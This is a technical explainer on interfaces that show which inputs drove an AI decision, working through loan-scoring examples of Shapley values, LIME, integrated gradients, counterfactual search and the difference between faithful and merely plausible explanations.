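# Interfaces that show which inputs drove an AI decision, and whether the explanation matches what the model computed

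## What a contribution display shows and what would make it accurate

Lenders, hospitals and employers use software to score cases such as loan applications, scans or CVs. Many of these systems include a contribution display, which puts a bar, a percentage or a patch of colour next to each piece of information about a case to indicate how much it counted toward the score. The display can be wrong, and a person looking at it usually can't tell whether it is.

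### One loan refusal

In a hypothetical example, a loan officer sees an applicant's risk score of 56, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or above. Three bars under the score show late payments at +12, card balance at +6 and income at −2. A sentence under the bars lists the main reasons as recent late payments and a high card balance.

The facts about the applicant are the inputs, and the model is the procedure that turns them into a score. Each bar shows a contribution, the number an explanation method assigns to one input for its part in one output. The three contributions add up to 16, the difference between this applicant's score of 56 and the average applicant's 40. The average applicant is the baseline, the reference case or population against which the method measures contributions.

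This model is simple enough to check by hand. It starts at 41 points, adds 4 for each late payment in the past two years, adds 1 for each tenth of the card limit in use, and subtracts 1 for each $5,000 of income. The applicant has four late payments, uses 90% of the limit and earns $50,000. The average applicant has one late payment, uses 30% and earns $40,000. The applicant's three extra late payments add 4 points each, which gives 12 points for that bar, and the other bars are calculated the same way. A model whose score is a sum of one term per input is called additive, and anyone who has the formula can read off each input's part exactly. Many models combine their inputs in ways that can't be split into one term per input. The usual method for these is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

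Even in the additive case, the bars depend on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with the average approved customer, who has no late payments, uses 20% of the limit, earns $60,000 and scores 31. The bars become +16, +7 and +2. The income bar has changed sign, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both sets of bars are correct. The first breaks down the 16-point difference between this person's score of 56 and the average applicant's 40, and the second breaks down the 25-point difference from the approved customers' average of 31. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the average score can be one that no actual case would receive, so the comparison may not be with any real person.

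In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) found the same dependence with real data from Lending Club, a US loan company. Their model gave one high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for a refusal, and they calculated the contributions to that score twice.

| Input | Against all applicants (average score 0.14) | Against accepted applicants (average score 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
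| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A borrower who saw only the first column would conclude that income, debt and credit score did not affect the refusal. Contributions can change with the reference population even when the model is simple. *Do not explain without context* (2021) shows this with a credit score that is just a weighted sum of wages and savings.

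The right baseline depends on what the reader wants to know. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that a refused applicant should be compared with someone close to the approval threshold, because the explanation has to show why the applicant was refused rather than approved. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposes a method for producing loan-refusal reasons. The method allows a baseline near the threshold, but the paper's example uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

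Averaging over a whole population can also hide an input's influence, because large positive and negative contributions cancel out. For example, in a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day contributed an average of only 3 rentals to a prediction of 210. But when they compared the prediction with other hours one at a time, the hour of the day had the largest contribution in over 60% of the comparisons.

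### Forms of display and the questions they answer

Bars are only one option. The table shows the common forms as they might appear at the imaginary lender. The pairing of forms with questions largely follows *Questioning the AI*, in which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) sorted explanation methods by the user questions they can answer and then discussed the list with 20 designers at IBM.

| Form | At the lender | Question |
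|---|---|---|
| Bars | Late payments +12, card balance +6, income −2 | Why this score and not the baseline score? |
| Percentages | Late payments 60%, card balance 30%, income 10% | How big was each input's share? |
| Ranked reasons | First late payments, then card balance | Which inputs counted most? |
| Heat map | Shading over the words of a supporting letter | Which parts of this text or image counted? |
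| "What if" slider | Moving late payments from four to two brings the score to 48 | What would happen if this input were different? |
| Written rationale | A sentence about late payments and card use | Why, in ordinary words? |

The percentages come from the same three contributions as the bars but omit their signs, so the 10% for income looks like a tenth of the case against the applicant, even though income counted in the applicant's favour. The ranked list omits both the signs and the sizes. The slider instead reruns the model on a changed input. It can lead to a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had made two late payments instead of four.

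All of these concern a single decision. Liao and colleagues separate them from explanations of the whole model, which describe how the system works in general. The two can differ considerably. For example, income might affect scores more than any other input across the lender's customers but change this customer's score by only two points.

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) lists around ten families of explanation technique that an interface might present, from feature importance to prototypes. In practice, most interfaces use pictures to present explanations. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 100 articles, of which 85 described the design of their explanations and just one delivered them by voice.

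### Four steps from model to reader

Cappuccio and colleagues distinguish between generating an explanation and presenting it. Including the model and the reader gives four steps, each of which can go wrong: the model computes a score, an explanation method summarises the computation, the interface simplifies the summary, and a person draws a conclusion.

When an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the model. In one standard language research task, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) note in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that models do decently when they see only the second sentence, because the test items contain accidental statistical cues. A display that exposed this shortcut would look odd but be accurate.

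An error in the method is harder to spot. Merrick and Taly invented a model that recommends hiring a furniture mover if the applicant is male and ignores everything else. In their made-up data, every good lifter is a man. They tested it with SHAP, a family of methods that applies Shapley values to models. For a man who lifts well, the original version of SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. This version estimates a missing input from the known ones, so knowing that an applicant lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1, just as knowing he is male does. A manager checking the system for discrimination would see two equal bars, one of them for an input the model never uses. KernelSHAP, a variant that ignores the statistical link between the inputs, gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several more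 versions that disagree with one another.

The interface can then leave out factors that the method correctly identified. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and these notices list only a few. Shanklin and colleagues give an example on the log-odds scale, which expresses probabilities in a form suited to adding up evidence. A short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's risk by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation divides the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had the wrong figure for card use, this notice would give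 the applicant no reason to check it, whereas a list of all four factors would at least have included it.

Finally, a reader can misinterpret an accurate display. For the applicant with the −2 bar, earning another $35,000 a year would lower the score by 7 points to 49, under the threshold. But the applicant might reasonably conclude from the bar that income is not the problem and that earning more would not help. The bar is accurate as a comparison with the average applicant, but it doesn't show how the score would change if this applicant earned more.

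### Faithfulness, and three things people confuse with it

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the definitions that most later work uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can have one without the other. A printout of every number inside a model would be perfectly faithful but would convince no one. If the explanation instead listed the inputs that users said they would have relied on themselves, they would find it very convincing even though it had nothing to do with the model.

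Whether the decision was correct is another separate question. Suppose three of the applicant's four late payments belong to someone else with the same name. The +12 bar is faithful because the model did count four, but the refusal is wrong because the score would be 44 with the right record. In this case, the faithful bar also lets the applicant catch the error.

Suppose a second lender's model relies mainly on postcodes. A separate program, trained on sentences that loan officers used to write, produces the reasons. It gives "recent late payments" because officers often did. If this applicant would have defaulted, the refusal was right, but the explanation is still unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg say that explanation generators of this kind have no guarantee of faithfulness. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge sees a prediction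 that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Faithfulness is also confused with agreement, often called fidelity, which is how often an explanation that can itself make predictions gives the same answers as the model. If late payers cluster in certain postcodes, a rule about late payments could reproduce most of the second lender's decisions without identifying what drives them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. They set out this assumption without defending it. Lyu and colleagues reject it because different sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order by quite different steps. On their view, disagreement with the model counts against an explanation, but agreement does not establish that the explanation is faithful.

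Users cannot judge whether an explanation matches what the model computed by looking at it, because they would already have to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be accurate to improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, because highlighted punctuation would warn them not to trust the answer, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached it.

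Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of reasons can be read in at least two ways. It can mean that the decision depends on the listed inputs, or that those inputs were enough to produce it. Both are true at the first lender. Setting late payments and card balance to their average values lowers the score to 38, while setting only income to its average leaves it at 58, which is still a refusal. Another lender might add a penalty for either a bankruptcy or a court judgment. If an applicant has both, a notice that names only the bankruptcy lists enough to produce the penalty, but the penalty doesn't depend on the bankruptcy because the court judgment would trigger it anyway.

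Researchers have developed scores for both readings, and a third score for whether the contributions predict how the output changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. This seems right, but their analysis covers only tests that compare a model's scores on different inputs. Showing that an explanation matches the steps inside the model requires more than such tests.

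Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs. They ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of case, rather than reject it over a single counterexample.

### From rule traces to neural networks

The problem was smaller in the 1970s, when expert systems worked from if-then rules supplied by specialists and could print the rules they had used. The best-known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, MYCIN's explanations began with a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe added to display the current rule in code. The group realised that an English version would help physicians too, and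 by 1975 Randy Davis had expanded this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The program lists what it has already established about the organism, such as its shape and its reaction to a laboratory stain, and then prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. If the physician types HOW and the number of an established fact, the program shows the rules behind that fact, or replies "You said so" if the physician had entered it. To make this possible, MYCIN recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including why any rule failed. The explanation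 and the advice came from the same rules and the same record, so there was little room for them to differ.

MYCIN's trace accurately showed the program's steps, but it could still leave a physician unsatisfied because it didn't give the medical reasons behind them. One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but Clancey observed in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that this reason was nowhere in the program. MYCIN also often asked one question before another because someone had typed in one rule before another.

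A neural network has no such readable trace. Lyu and colleagues contrast it with a decision tree, in which every branching point is a rule. Every number in a network can be inspected, but it is far from clear what any one unit or layer represents or how it affects the output. Developers therefore mostly rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. Some researchers would rather build models that people can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg want such models' readability tested too, because earlier claims that the "attention" weights inside language models were readable were seriously questioned.

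Language models can also give a stated reason for their own output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares these stated reasons with highlighted words and step-by-step reasoning, and stresses that researchers cannot check any of the three directly against the true decision process, because they cannot observe it. They have to use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. For the bars on a loan screen, testing usually starts with replacing some of the inputs and seeing what happens to the score.

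## How contributions are calculated

Software calculates most contributions by replacing inputs and rerunning the model. The methods differ in which inputs they replace, what values they substitute and how they average the results. Each of these choices can change the reported contributions even when the model stays the same.

### Additive models

An additive model doesn't need to be replaced, because its contributions are already in its formula. Its terms can be curves as well as straight lines like those in the first loan example. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a separate curve for each input. Training makes many tiny corrections, one input at a time in rotation, so that the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and produces a lookup table for each input. To score an applicant, the software looks up one number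 per input and adds these numbers to a constant. The numbers are the contributions, which is why *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the model's explanations exact. Nori and colleagues also found the model about as accurate as less readable ones. On a benchmark for predicting income, it scored 0.928, against 0.922 for the popular XGBoost, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Results like this support the argument for using only readable models.

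The terms add up exactly, but often in units that few users know. For a yes-or-no prediction, the sum is usually in log-odds, which the model then converts to a probability. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but 95% only to 98%, so the bar doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. The curves are also estimates, as *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) points out, and training on a different sample of customers would produce somewhat different ones. The bar shows exactly how much late payments contributed to this model's score, but it only approximates how risky late payers are.

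Inputs that work together cause more trouble. Suppose a lender uses this model:

Risk = 10 + 20L + 10M + 30LM

L is 1 if the applicant has a late payment, M is 1 if the applicant has a high balance, and each is otherwise 0. The score is 10 with neither, 30 with only a late payment, 20 with only a high balance, and 70 with both. The applicant in this example has both. The starting score of 10, the 20 points a late payment adds on its own, and the 10 points a high balance adds on its own total 40. The remaining 30 points appear only when L and M are both 1, so they can't be attributed to either input alone.

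An Explainable Boosting Machine can include terms for pairs of inputs, and a display could give this pair its own bar. Someone still has to decide how much of the effect belongs to the pair's term and how much to the single-input terms. *DNAMite* (2024) describes a convention called purification, which moves the part of the pair's effect that each input has on average into that input's own term. If 10% of applicants have a late payment and 50% have a high balance, independently of each other, the purified formula is 8.5 + 35L + 13M + 30(L − 0.1)(M − 0.5). It gives the same four scores as before, but the coefficient of L is now 35 instead of 20. A display with only one bar per input has to divide the pair's entire effect between the two inputs.

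### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly near the case in question. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) sets out the procedure. The software makes copies of the case with random parts switched off, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photo, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The fitted weights are the contributions.

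LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any model that the software can run repeatedly. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees, and this took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from an image-recognition network took around ten minutes. LIME also showed that one of their models, which sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

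The loan example has only two inputs, so there are four possible copies of the applicant, including the original. If each switched-off input halves a copy's weight, the best fit gives 40 to the late payment and 30 to the high balance. If all four copies have equal weight, the best fit gives 35 and 25. As the weight concentrates on the closest copies, the contributions approach 50 and 40. The model doesn't determine how fast the weights fall, so the developer has to choose.

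A straight-line fit is also only an approximation. In the 40-and-30 version, the fitted formula gives the applicant a score of about 67, not 70. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be too irregular for a straight line to fit well, even close to the case, and that switching parts off can miss the real reason. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", no single patch of the photo explains the label. They suggest estimating how well the fit matches the model on the altered copies and showing this estimate to the user.

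Random sampling adds another source of error because each run uses different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the resulting uncertainty is too important to overlook. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) criticizes local fits themselves, because their estimates of importance can vary widely even when the model has a single input.

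### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. To apply it to a model, the software treats the inputs as participants that join one at a time. It needs a score for every partial group, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function, v. If S is a group of inputs, v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from the baseline. With n inputs in total, the contribution of input i is:

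φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the inputs join in random order. The second bracket is how much i adds when it joins S.

The table gives every score the formula needs for the applicant with both L and M. The first baseline is an applicant with neither problem. The second is the population in which 10% have a late payment, 50% have a high balance, and the two occur independently.

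| Applicant's values used | Baseline: neither problem | Baseline: population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18.5 |
| Late payment only | 30 | 50 |
| High balance only | 20 | 25 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |

The calculation starts from the applicant with neither problem. The late payment adds 20 points if it is included first and 50 if it is included after the high balance, so its contribution is the average, 35. The high balance adds 10 points if it is included first and 40 if it is included second, so its contribution is 25. The late payment therefore accounts for 58% of the 60-point difference between the two applicants, and the high balance accounts for 42%.

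Measured against the population, the late payment adds 31.5 or 45, an average of 38.25. The high balance adds 6.5 or 20, an average of 13.25. The shares are now 74% and 26%. Half the population has a high balance, so having one does less to set this applicant apart. The model and the applicant are the same, but the second display makes the balance look minor, even though the score would fall to 30 without it.

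Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to the total, interchangeable participants must get equal amounts, a participant who never adds anything must get nothing, and a participant's contribution to two projects combined must equal the sum of their contributions to each. These conditions make the 35 and 25 easy to check. L gets the 20 from 20L, M gets the 10 from 10M, and each gets 15 from 30LM because L and M are interchangeable in that term.

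Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and justified it with a similar uniqueness result. They showed that LIME and several other methods produce explanations of the same additive form, and that LIME's usual settings can violate the conditions. But the answer is unique only once someone has chosen v. The rule gives one answer for each of the two versions of v in the table.

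The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs there are over a million groups, and each may need an average over many baseline cases. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs, so most software approximates. One method samples random joining orders, but halving its typical error takes four times as many samples. KernelSHAP instead fits a weighted sum, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee derived weights for the groups so that the fit gives the Shapley values if it includes every group. The fit must also match the model exactly when all the inputs are present and when none are. For the loan applicant with the first baseline, it must therefore give 10 with no inputs present and 70 with all of them, and the contributions are again 35 and 25. With more inputs, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the groups, so the result is an estimate.

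Both of these shortcuts use only the model's outputs. TreeSHAP requires access to the model's internal structure and works only on models built from decision trees, but it calculates exact values in a practical amount of time.

### Integrated gradients

A small photo of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so adding them one at a time, even in a single order, would take 10,000 runs of the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed using gradients for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Software for training networks already computes gradients for all the inputs at once.

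The gradient at the case itself can be misleading, because a network's output often levels off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that computes 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, almost the maximum possible. But at x = 1 the gradient is only 0.034, so the input looks nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case:

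IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here F is the model, x is the case, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the way along the line. For the loan applicant, the line runs from L = 0 and M = 0 to L = 1 and M = 1. It passes through applicants with half a late payment, who don't exist, but the formula can still compute their scores. The gradient for L is 20 + 30M, which rises from 20 to 50 along the line and averages 35. The gradient for M averages 25. Each input changes by 1, so these averages are the contributions, and they match the Shapley values.

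Integrated gradients and the Shapley value don't always give the same contributions. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the case has the values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give the first input the whole output of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the case. The Shapley value gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that a list of desirable properties uniquely determined integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers found counterexamples to this claim, and they offer other lists that do uniquely determine the method.

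The method needs access to the network's gradients, and its results are approximate because software adds up the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%, though a translation network took up to 1,000. With 20 points, their formula gives contributions of 35.75 and 25.75 for the loan applicant, which add up to 61.5, while the true difference in scores is 60. They recommend that developers check this sum and add more points if it is off. An applicant could run the same check only if the display showed both scores.

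For photos, they suggest an all-black baseline because it contains no objects. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the case and the baseline, so a black pixel gets a contribution of zero however the network uses it. This could matter on a medical scan if a dark spot indicates disease. Sarpong and Commey think an all-zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. They cite earlier work in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most contributions.

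### Counterfactual search

Counterfactual search doesn't divide up the score at all. It looks for a similar case that would have had a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* does this by looking for the altered case x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the altered case's score f(x′) is from the target score y′, and the second measures how far the altered case x′ is from the real case x. The software raises λ, the weight on reaching the target, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Gradients make the search efficient, but simpler searches can work with only the model's outputs.

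The search can stop at an answer that is better than its immediate neighbours but isn't the closest overall. The method in the 2017 paper therefore restarts the search from random points and keeps the best result. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) treats the truly closest case and the typical search result as separate kinds of explanation, because the search guarantees only that the outcome is different.

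"Closest" also depends on how the software measures distance. The 2017 paper describes a network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, previous grades and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. With raw distances, the closest values that would bring the prediction down to average were a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Exam scores vary over a much wider range than grade averages, so even a huge change in grades counted as a small distance. Rescaling the distances to correct for this gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. Other methods minimise the number of inputs that change, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that they can give different explanations from those based on distance.

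If the lender with inputs L and M refuses scores of 50 or above, the applicant with both could be approved after either of two equally small changes. Removing the late payment lowers the score to 20, and removing the high balance lowers it to 30. A search that returns one answer might name only the balance, which got 26% of the credit when measured against the population. That answer doesn't show that the late payment was irrelevant. The 2017 paper makes the same point about discrimination. If the search changes someone's race to get a different outcome, the decision depends on race, but race may also have mattered when the search leaves it unchanged.

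### When inputs are correlated

So far L and M have been independent, but in real data people with late payments often have high balances too. Take an extreme case in which M always equals L, each is present in half the population, and the model is:

Risk = 10 + 40L

The model never uses M. The average score is 30 and an applicant with both problems scores 50, which leaves 20 points to divide. The Shapley calculation requires a score for an applicant when only M is known, and the missing L can be filled in two ways.

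When only M is known, the software can draw L from the whole population, regardless of M. The expected score then stays at 30, so L gets 20 points and M gets 0. Researchers call these interventional or marginal values. The software can instead draw L from people who also have a high balance. All of them have late payments, so the expected score rises to 50. Whichever input joins first adds all 20 points, so averaging over both orders gives each input 10. These are conditional or observational values, and they credit M even though the model never uses it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but they often assumed independent inputs to make the calculation practical, which gives interventional values.

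Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that interventional and conditional values suit different purposes. To make the case for interventional values, they trained a model to predict default on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's inputs by contribution, and set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking gave credit to inputs that the model barely used, so changing them had little effect on the prediction.

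One argument for conditional values comes from biology. Researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Ranking the genes by conditional contributions recovered more of the 40. A model often uses only one gene from a correlated group, and a researcher deciding which genes to test next doesn't want to miss the others.

Conditional values may also help expose discrimination. In redlining, lenders refused people in certain neighbourhoods, which let them exclude racial groups without asking about race. A model that uses postcodes but not race could do the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* explains that conditional values may give race a contribution in such a model, and that some researchers count this as an advantage. Chen and colleagues see the same potential, but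 note that an auditor could also look directly for correlations between race and the model's inputs.

Interventional values seem the better choice for a display that is supposed to show what the model computed. Consider two other models, Risk = 10 + 40M and Risk = 10 + 20L + 20M. In a population where M always equals L, they give everyone the same score as the original. The conditional values are 10 and 10 for all three models, so a reader can't use them to tell which inputs a model uses. The interventional values are 20 and 0 for the original model, 0 and 20 for the one that uses only M, and 10 and 10 for the one that uses both. The difference between the models matters to an applicant who pays off the balance while the late payment stays on file. The original model would still give a score of 50, the model that uses only M would give 10, and the model that uses both would give 30.

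However, interventional values depend on cases that never occur in the data, such as a late payment without a high balance. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated inputs, where many of the combinations the method tests lie well outside the training data. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Conditional values avoid these cases but require a second model to estimate how the inputs depend on one another, and that model has errors of its own. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of conditional values when the inputs are meaningfully correlated.

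Developers may make this choice without noticing, because the SHAP software package sets TreeSHAP to "auto" by default. The package's documentation also lists interventional and path-dependent settings. The path-dependent setting estimates the conditional version from the training cases that went down each branch.

### Why percentages mislead

Many displays convert contributions to percentages, which works reasonably well when all the contributions have the same sign. When the signs differ, the percentages depend on which total the software divides by. Suppose late payments contribute +40, income −30 and card balance +10. Late payments are then 200% of the net total, which is 20, but 50% of the total ignoring signs, which is 80.

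| Input | Contribution | Share of net total | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +40 | 200% | 50% |
| Income | −30 | −150% | 37.5% |
| Card balance | +10 | 50% | 12.5% |

The net shares add up to 100%, but few readers would know how to interpret a share of 200%. Net shares also become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. If income contributed −49, the net total would be 1 and the late payments' share would be 4,000%, although their contribution would still be 40. The absolute shares look more sensible, but like the first lender's percentages, they don't show whether each contribution was positive or negative. Sundararajan and colleagues used net shares to explain a prediction about a molecule. Bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

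Percentages also don't show the size of the total being divided. Contributions of +40 and +20 give the same shares as contributions of +2 and +1. In the example with L and M, the late payment's share rises from 58% to 74% between the two baselines, while the total falls from 60 points to 51.5.

Overall rankings of inputs can also understate those that matter a lot in a few cases. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) reports that common tools rank inputs by the average size of their contributions over all the training cases, ignoring sign. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 40 points but only 1% of customers have one. The average size of its contribution is about 0.8, so it ranks below an input that moves everyone's score by 2. All ten developers in a preliminary study by Okeson and colleagues used such rankings, and some knew that the rankings could hide rare but powerful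 inputs.

### What a display has to state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for research papers that report contributions. A loan screen has less room, but people need four pieces of information to interpret its numbers.

The display should state the baseline first, ideally with its score, so that a reader can check that the bars add up to the difference between that score and the applicant's. When inputs are correlated, it should also state how the software filled in missing inputs, so that an applicant who sees a bar for a high balance can tell whether the model uses the balance at all. It should give the units, whether points, log-odds or percentage points of probability, and say what any percentages are percentages of.

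The fourth is the approximation error, which is easy to underestimate. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with a credit-risk model explained by interventional TreeSHAP, using 1,000 past records as the baseline, and list the calculation as exact with no sampling error. It is exact for those 1,000 records, but another 1,000 would give slightly different contributions. In the example with L and M, the late payment's contribution of 38.25 would typically shift by about half a point between a sample of 1,000 records and the population, and by about one and a half points with a sample of 100.

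For that applicant, the label could read, "Contributions are in risk points above the average score of 18.5 for 1,000 past applicants. Missing inputs were filled in independently. The typical error is half a point."

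## What can be proved about contribution scores

Readers can be unable to tell from a contribution score what would happen if an input changed, even when the software calculated the score exactly. Since 2022 several research groups have proved limits of this kind. Most of the proofs assume exact calculations and an honest lender, so more computing power or good faith would not remove the limits. But each proof also makes assumptions about the model, the method or the question, and a designer can change some of those assumptions.

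### The same bar for opposite behaviour

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, which comes in five equally common levels, and the lender again refuses anyone who scores 50 or above. The table shows two models the lender might use.

| Income level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under model A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Score under model B | 60 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

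An applicant at level 3 scores 50 under both models, 10 above the average, so the income bar is +10 either way. Moving up to level 4 would raise the score to 60 under model A but lower it to 40 under model B, where the lender would approve the loan. The applicant can't tell from the bar which of these would happen.

The bar can also change when the model's scores near the applicant stay the same. If model A gave a score of 80 at levels 1 and 5 and kept its scores at levels 2 to 4, the average would be 60 and the bar would be −10.

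Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this can happen with any complete and linear method. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the case's output and the average output. It is linear if, in an additive model, each input's contribution depends only on that input's own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For any behaviour near a case and any number, some model behaves that way near the case and has an input whose contribution is that number. The proof works much like the income example. It keeps the model unchanged near the case and adjusts it further away until the average produces the desired contribution.

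Therefore, no rule for reading the bar can guarantee better results than guessing. Suppose a reader who sees +10 answers "the score will rise at level 4" with probability q. The reader is right with probability q if the lender uses model A, and with probability 1 − q if it uses model B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is no higher than 1/2, which is what the reader would get by tossing a coin.

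A contribution of zero doesn't establish that an input has no effect. If the five income scores were 60, 30, 50, 70 and 40, the applicant's bar would be zero, yet moving up one level would add 20 points. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of cancer trials that made this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem is about the worst case, and contribution scores might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the contribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether contributions predicted the effect of changing one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients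 were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was near chance. So the problem extends beyond contrived models, although the image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, and one pixel seldom matters much on its own.

The proof assumes that the model can be nonlinear away from the case being explained, and that the reader sees only the contribution. A designer can change either condition. In a linear model, the reader can work out the slope from a bar and its baseline. If an income $10,000 above average contributes −2, each extra $5,000 contributes −1. With other models, the display can rerun the model on changed inputs and show the results. Showing all five scores would answer the income question.

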